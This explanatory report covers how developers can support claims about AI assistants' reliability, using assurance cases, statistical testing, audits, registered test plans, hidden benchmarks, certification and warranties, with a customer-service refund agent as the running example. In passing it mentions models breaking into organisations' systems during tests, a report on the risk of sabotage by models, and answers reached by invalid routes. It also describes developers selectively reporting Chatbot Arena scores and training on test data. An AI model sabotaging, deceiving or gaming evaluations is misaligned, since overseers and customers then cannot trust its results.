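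Asking the same checker several times has a similar limit. Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong refunds. If it has a 10% chance of missing each one, three independent checks together miss only 0.1%. But if it always misses the 8% that involve gift vouchers, and about 2% of the others, three checks still miss 8%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a checker on the mistakes of the model it will check. A model can also be more likely to accept its own mistakes than another model's. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), this happened when six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer.

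The evidence on checkers from different companies is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders and found that only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped. This is encouraging, though two graders that were each wrong in 20% of cases would share 11% of their errors even if they erred independently. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on about 3% of questions, all 15 models in a group were wrong, far more than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest. A different model is probably the better checker, but the developer still has to measure how often both fail on the same case.

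### Other ways to combine evidence

Adding failure rates is safer than multiplying them, because the chance that at least one of several failures happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. If 1 real request in 100 involved an out-of-date order record, this fault would add at most 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or 0.6 severe failures per 1,000 requests. The same rule applies to confidence. If a case relies on three statistical limits that each hold with 95% confidence, all three hold with at least 85% confidence.

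A proof and a test can also support each other. If a test shows that at most 1% of requests end in a wrong refund, and a proof shows that no refund exceeds €200, then wrong refunds cost the shop at most €2 per request on average. Multiplying the two limits requires no assumption about independence, because the €200 limit applies to every refund.

When developers have tested the parts of a system but not the whole, they can calculate upper and lower limits on the whole system's success rate without assuming that the parts succeed or fail independently. The range between these limits is often too wide to be useful. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, the chance that all four succeed on the same task could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Records of which agents succeeded on the same tasks narrow the range. In one experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, four agents all succeeded on 53% of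 717 tasks. The lower limit calculated from data on single agents and pairs was only 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%. If the developer can test the whole system, doing so is simpler.

Some researchers want to calculate a single confidence figure for an entire case. Researchers at NASA (2016) knew of little evidence that any such method gives trustworthy results. Supporters of these methods usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Readers learn more from a list of doubts about the case than from a figure such as "87% certain".

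### What the refund developer should claim instead

With 8 severe failures in 2,000 requests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 7.2 in 1,000. Even with 0.6 added for out-of-date records, it stays below 1 in 100. The developer could therefore claim:

"At most 1 in 100 honest requests in English about one order of up to €200 ends in a wrong refund. No order receives more than €200 in refunds."

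This rate is ten times the one the developer wanted to advertise. The shop may still accept it, because it now knows the most the mistakes are likely to cost. The second sentence also depends on the developer checking that the database never lists an order twice.

To support the original claim, the developer has to improve the product. An ordinary program could compare each refund with the price paid and the record of returned goods, which would catch many of the language model's mistakes, whatever their cause. By the 3/n rule, the complete system would then have to handle about 3,000 new requests without a severe failure. The developer couldn't reuse the old requests for this test, because it used the mistakes made on them to design the repair.

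### Cases for machine learning

Researchers at the University of York published a method for building such cases in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Describe what the learned component does in the larger system.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Collect suitable data and check them.
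4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers haven't used.
6. Put it into the system and test it there.

At each stage, the developer fills in a standard GSN argument. For example, a carmaker might begin with the requirement that a car must not hit people on a crossing. It then has to work out at what distance and in what light the camera software must detect a pedestrian. This is much harder for a chatbot, because its requirements are difficult to measure. The refund developer would also have trouble with the stages on data and training, because it rents its language model from another company. An honest developer would mark the goals in those stages with the GSN symbol for a goal that still lacks support.

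UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. Its main author was Phil Koopman, who wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. The standard lists many topics that the case has to address, but sets no maximum crash rate. It also calls for companies to choose indicators that reveal when a claim stops being true. For example, if the case assumes that a car notices cyclists in time, the company could count late detections, which might rise well before anyone is hit.

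Safety cases for general-purpose models are newer. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out an argument that a model can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks because it lacks the ability. The developer identifies ways the model could do harm, chooses test tasks for each, and cites low scores as evidence. But in 2026 models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, so developers of the strongest models now have to rely on safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

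### When the conclusion comes first

The main objection to assurance cases is that their writers know which conclusion they want. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, describes the Nimrod safety case in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The air force had left the work to the manufacturers, who took four years. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part, and few of them knew the case existed. About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official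 review's explanation that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

Nancy Leveson of MIT has made similar criticisms of safety cases in general. According to Hawkins, she objects that writers look for evidence that supports their conclusion and tend to ignore the rest, that they often start only once the design is finished, and that the document becomes an end in itself. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

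This can happen even when everyone is honest. The refund developer got the answer it had hoped for from its multiplication, so it had little reason to question whether made-up mistakes were a fair test. If it had got 5 in 1,000, it would probably have checked the method at once.

Diagrams can make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". But he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases". He wants them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. For the clothes shop, those people would include the refund staff, who may know that exchanged items appear twice in the order database.

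### Doubts, reviewers and expiry

Hawkins proposes that developers look for reasons the argument might be wrong each time they add a level to it, and deal with those reasons before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case. Hawkins uses an insulin pump to show how to apply the method, but this example doesn't establish that the method reduces bias.

Writing down defeaters gives reviewers something specific to check. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reasons for it, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. If the developer dismisses a doubt, they have to explain why on the card. This matters because a developer can fill a case with trivial, easily answered doubts, which makes the argument look stronger than it is.

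Language models can suggest doubts that an argument's writers missed, though someone still has to decide which suggestions matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 such suggestions for two industrial cases. One case concerns a cruise control that uses machine learning to keep its distance from other cars. A suggested doubt was that nobody had analysed how the system worked internally, so engineers might be unable to predict or prevent some of its failures.

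A case also needs expiry conditions because, as Pan and colleagues warn, evidence may no longer hold once the system changes. Richard and colleagues want each remaining uncertainty to have an expiry condition and a named owner.

The case for the refund agent could lapse whenever the provider changes the model, the shop changes its returns policy, or a monthly audit of 1,000 requests finds more than ten severe failures. The audit would find that many in only about one month in 350 if the true rate is still 4 in 1,000, but 99% of the time if the rate rose to 20 in 1,000. After such a result, the owner would need the authority to switch off automatic refunds until the developer had found the cause.

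## Why outsiders doubt the evidence and what can persuade them

An honest and complete assurance case can still leave a customer unconvinced. The developer usually picks the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish, so a customer who reads about five successful tests can't tell how many others the developer ran.

### Why careful testing may not pay

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Sellers know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The cars still for sale are worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and good cars can stop selling even though people want them.

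Suppose that half of the assistants a phone company could buy come from careful developers and half from careless ones. The figures are invented.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the assistant to the phone company | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| Yearly cost to the developer | €80,000 | €30,000 |

If the company can't tell the two apart, it will pay at most the average value, €70,000. A careful developer would lose €10,000 at that price, so it has to leave the market or cut its testing. The company then expects every assistant to come from a careless developer and won't pay more than €40,000. Both sides would have been €10,000 better off if the careful developer had sold its assistant for €90,000.

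For common failures, the real market probably works better than Akerlof's model, because a customer notices within weeks that an assistant gets one request in ten wrong, and tells others. Reputation works much less well for a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, since many customers will never see one. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as remedies. Anybody can write "rigorously tested" on a website, so evidence is worth a higher price only if a careless developer can't easily imitate it.

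### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins and losses into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

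*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and have only one score published. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, it tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

Because votes vary by chance, the best score out of several tends to be too high. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, enough to raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 57%.

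LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this difference arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 52% of contests, and it expects this gain to vanish as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

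That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score exploits this margin. The margins were about 21 points either way, wide enough that the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. New votes would remove this error but not a lead that comes from real differences between versions. LMArena considers helping developers find their best model a benefit of the leaderboard, but the version that wins the most votes isn't necessarily the most reliable.

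LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer may test several versions, subject to capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that LMArena hadn't addressed unpublished scores in its first reply, and the label wouldn't reveal them either. Many of the study's researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

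### Leaked questions and results nobody can repeat

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many test questions and their answers also appear. If 30% of a test's questions have leaked and a model gets all of those right but only 70% of the others, it scores 79%. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

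A developer can get a similar advantage without copying any questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so the result can't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on one kind of question can double a score without making the model much better in general.

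Outsiders can't check other results because they don't know what the testers ran. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, and users who tried it were puzzled that it ranked so high. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released.

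Even testers with good intentions struggle to make their results repeatable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers have updated models in the middle of a test and swapped in weaker versions when their servers were busy. Testers often don't publish their prompts or settings, and small differences in either can change the result. To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact model version, the date, the prompts, the surrounding software, the amount of reasoning allowed and the grading rules.

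Confidentiality makes all these problems harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers almost always work under private contracts whose terms regulators and the public can't see. Developers can influence what the testers examine, when they do it and what they may publish. Some companies say that outsiders tested a model but don't name them, so customers can't ask the testers what they found.

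### Registering a test plan in advance

A developer registers a test plan by publishing it or depositing it with a third party before testing begins. The plan fixes the model version, the test cases, the number of runs, what counts as a failure and the threshold. The developer also promises to publish the result, whatever it is. Anyone can then compare the report with the plan and see if a test is missing.

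Medical researchers have used registration for years. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment had a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But the drop is a reason to suspect that some of the earlier trials succeeded because researchers chose the outcome after seeing the data.

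AI testers can do the same, and the Stanford and Yale researchers who tested legal research tools registered their study beforehand. The paperwork takes hours rather than weeks. But a developer can run the tests privately first and register only those it knows it will pass. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed stricter rules for the leaderboard, under which every score, including those of private versions, would stay public and no developer could test more than a few versions at once.

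Registration is also difficult for products that change every month. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, it can't complete the plan as written. It should publish a dated amendment and the results it already has, instead of quietly starting again.

### Hidden tests run by a third party

Developers can't train a model on test questions they never see. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the voluntary Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that NIST keeps secret. Organisations with data can submit a dataset and a task, and NIST measures how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and see how they compare.

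NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which require models to interpret images.

| Subject | Number of trials | What NIST measures |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Spotting public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

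If a model made no mistakes in the 10,000 genome trials and the trials were independent, the 3/n rule could support a claim of at most 3 errors in 10,000 on images like those in the test. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* about the programme that performance on new data and tasks may well differ, and it doesn't endorse any product.

AITE is also still very small. According to the road map by NIST (2026), it started with results from a single model. The agency hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually but gives no dates, and in the early phases it will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. If the programme grows, a group of phone companies could submit their own past requests and let developers compete on them. The results would be far more useful to the companies than a general ranking. NIST treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government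 category that restricts who may see it.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Researchers could find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench only because the tasks were public. With a hidden test, customers have to trust whoever keeps it. The questions can also leak gradually. If testers send them to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, and a developer who submits one version after another can learn from the scores which kinds of answers score well. Hidden tests therefore need new questions from time to time and a limit on submissions, which makes them expensive to maintain.

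### What an auditor has to see

An auditor can examine much more than a test score, including whether the developer left out bad results. How much an auditor can establish depends on the access the developer grants. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The right-hand column gives example questions for a claim about reliability.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it helps to answer |
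|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own requests | How often does the assistant fail on these requests? |
| Gray-box | Also part of the model's workings, such as its reasoning before it answers | Did it reach the right answer by an invalid route? |
| White-box | Also the weights and all internal activity | How likely are failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and internal documents | Did test questions leak, or did the developer drop bad results? |

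In January 2026, most outside testers of the leading models had only black-box access, often the same access as any paying customer. They rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes had only days. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on such assessments. Developers often refused to promise not to train on the testers' questions.

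A few assessments went deeper. The nonprofit METR reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of review is a good compromise when a company has real secrets to protect.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that customers can see how deep an audit went. Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as well as the model. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the methods for levels 3 and 4.

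Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and mainly needs to talk to staff (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Brundage and colleagues note that an audit report's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so the report, like an assurance case, needs expiry conditions.

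### Who pays the auditor

AI companies and philanthropists pay for most of these assessments. An auditor that depends on an AI company for money, or just for access to its next model, has a reason to soften bad findings. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it displeased Enron, and it sometimes had to judge work it had helped to design.

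Insurers, regulators or an industry fund could pay a model's evaluators in place of the developer. The best evidence that this might help is an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo et al., 2013). Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, auditors were randomly assigned to factories, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring factory emissions is also much simpler than assessing a language model.

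Independence depends on more than money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko reports that Chiodo expects auditors to find it hard to criticise staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards of Newcastle University expects redactions to become a political and commercial matter. These worries are reasonable, but Chiodo also says auditors lack staff interviews and daily access, so any arrangement has to trade closeness against independence. Rotating the auditors every year or two might help.

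Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they face other pressures. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of the US government's AI testing centre after its staff began reporting informally to the White House.

### Audits at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed an accord with the White House in September, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they also intend to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

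Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

Some states are going further. An Illinois law requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. California will keep a register of AI auditors and ban anyone not on it from offering audits, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

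The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that, under badly designed rules, outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if a company answered every complaint by pointing to a favourable but narrow audit. These audits also mostly concern catastrophic risks and safety controls, so a phone company won't learn from them how often an assistant pays the wrong refund.

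### Certification

A certifier checks a product or company against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. Customers don't have to read a long report, and they can compare certified suppliers more easily. Product testing laboratories have long worked this way. Manufacturers pay for the tests because many buyers avoid uncertified goods.

AIUC-1, from the AI Underwriting Company, is one scheme for AI agents. Desai reports that it is now offered jointly with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over security and similar matters. The AIUC-1 part includes technical tests of the agent every quarter. This is clearly better than testing once, but a provider can change a model several times between tests.

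A certificate shows only that a company or product met a particular standard. A SOC 2 report can show that a company controls who may read customers' data, but not that its assistant gives correct answers. Suppliers also learn to satisfy the checklist without necessarily improving the product. Before relying on a certificate, a customer should check its scope and the passing score. A small developer with a good product may be unable to afford certification.

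The most important factor is who does the checking. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US authorities had let Boeing do much of the certification work itself, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

### Warranties and insurance

A developer who has to pay for failures has a reason to prevent them. A customer can also learn something from a warranty that they can't learn from a test report, because a warranty costs a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose the phone company pays €25,000 a month for an assistant that handles 100,000 requests, and the developer promises to pay €200 for every severe failure.

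| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures per 1,000 requests | 0.2 | 2 |
| Severe failures per month | 20 | 200 |
| Payment under the warranty | €4,000 | €40,000 |

The careless developer would lose money every month, so it can't afford to make the promise. But this works only if somebody finds the failures. The phone company's auditors check a random 5,000 conversations a month, one in twenty, so they would find about ten of the 200 failures, and the careless developer would owe just €2,000. The contract should therefore scale up the payment to account for the unchecked conversations, for example by making the developer pay €4,000 instead of €200 for each severe failure the auditors find.

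Few developers offer anything like this. Several large providers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but standard terms usually exclude any warranty that the output is correct and cap what the provider has to pay. A small company's warranty may also be worthless if one expensive failure would bankrupt the company.

An insurer can take over part of that risk. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that covers losses caused by an AI tool's mistakes. It pays only if the tool performs worse than initially expected. If an assistant had been wrong 5% of the time all along, the policy wouldn't pay, but it might if the assistant got worse after an update. The insurer therefore has to measure the tool's performance at the start, which gives the customer an assessment from a company that loses money if the assessment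 is too optimistic.

Insurers share some of customers' doubts, however. They have few past claims on which to base prices. A single faulty model update could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas burglaries or car crashes are mostly unrelated. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. Until then, companies should check whether their existing insurance covers an AI agent's mistakes.

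### What a customer can do alone

A customer can get the most relevant evidence by testing the product on the requests it receives. The phone company could pick 1,000 past requests at random, have experienced staff agree on the right outcomes, and withhold those outcomes from the developer. For a few weeks, it could then have the assistant propose an action for each live request while staff continued to do the work, so the assistant's mistakes would do no harm. The main expense is staff time, about 83 hours for 1,000 requests at five minutes each.

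The company should set the pass mark before the trial. Suppose it can tolerate minor failures in at most 3% of requests. If it allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 trial requests, an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% has about an even chance of passing, and a slightly worse one will often pass too. If it allows at most 20, an assistant with a 3% failure rate passes only about 3% of the time, while one with a 1.5% failure rate still passes 92% of the time.

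By the 3/n rule, 1,000 requests are too few to show that severe failures are as rare as 1 in 1,000, so the company also needs a refund limit or a human check.

The contract then has to keep the evidence valid. Useful terms include:

- The developer gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and keeps the old version available during that time.
- The customer may repeat its trial on the new version and leave without a penalty if the version fails.
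- The developer reports every severe failure of the same product within three days, including those at other customers, without naming them.
- The customer keeps complete logs of requests, answers and actions.
- Both sides use the written failure definition, and a named third party settles disputes about it.

Some public buyers already have model clauses or guidance to draw on when writing contracts. The model clauses for public bodies in the EU that buy AI, updated in 2025, include annexes where the buyer and supplier can specify the required levels of accuracy and robustness. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in 2025 to seek contract terms that require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features.

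In practice, buyers often ask for less. Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that long-established purchasing rules largely determine which AI products cities buy and who has a say over them, and that some products bypass the usual bidding process. Careful questions in the bidding documents don't help when a city gets a tool through a free trial or an update to existing software.

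Small customers also have little power to negotiate with a large provider. They can still run their own trials, and a trade association could run one for all its members. Larger customers can do more. The Decoder, reporting on Brundage's campaign for outside audits, suggests that business customers and insurers could push AI companies to accept such audits even if no law requires them.

### What developers risk by disclosing more

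Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A detailed attack report can help other attackers, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. Training methods and customers' logs can contain trade secrets and personal data. If a company publishes its best test questions, both its rivals and the company itself can train models on them. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and that auditors must keep some of their methods private.

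Less obviously, a precise failure rate can already expose a developer to more legal risk under US advertising law than a vague boast. A company that reports its own incidents also attracts bad press, and may attract lawyers and regulators. If the most open companies get the most trouble, others will publish less. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith research and audits, provided that auditors follow accepted practice, so that the protection doesn't become a way to escape responsibility for harm. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

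None of these reasons justifies keeping everything secret. An attacker gains very little from knowing how many versions a developer tested, how many runs it left out, what it counted as a failure, or who paid the auditor. A developer can publish those facts for everyone, show failure logs to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and let an auditor see the test questions and whatever the public report leaves out.
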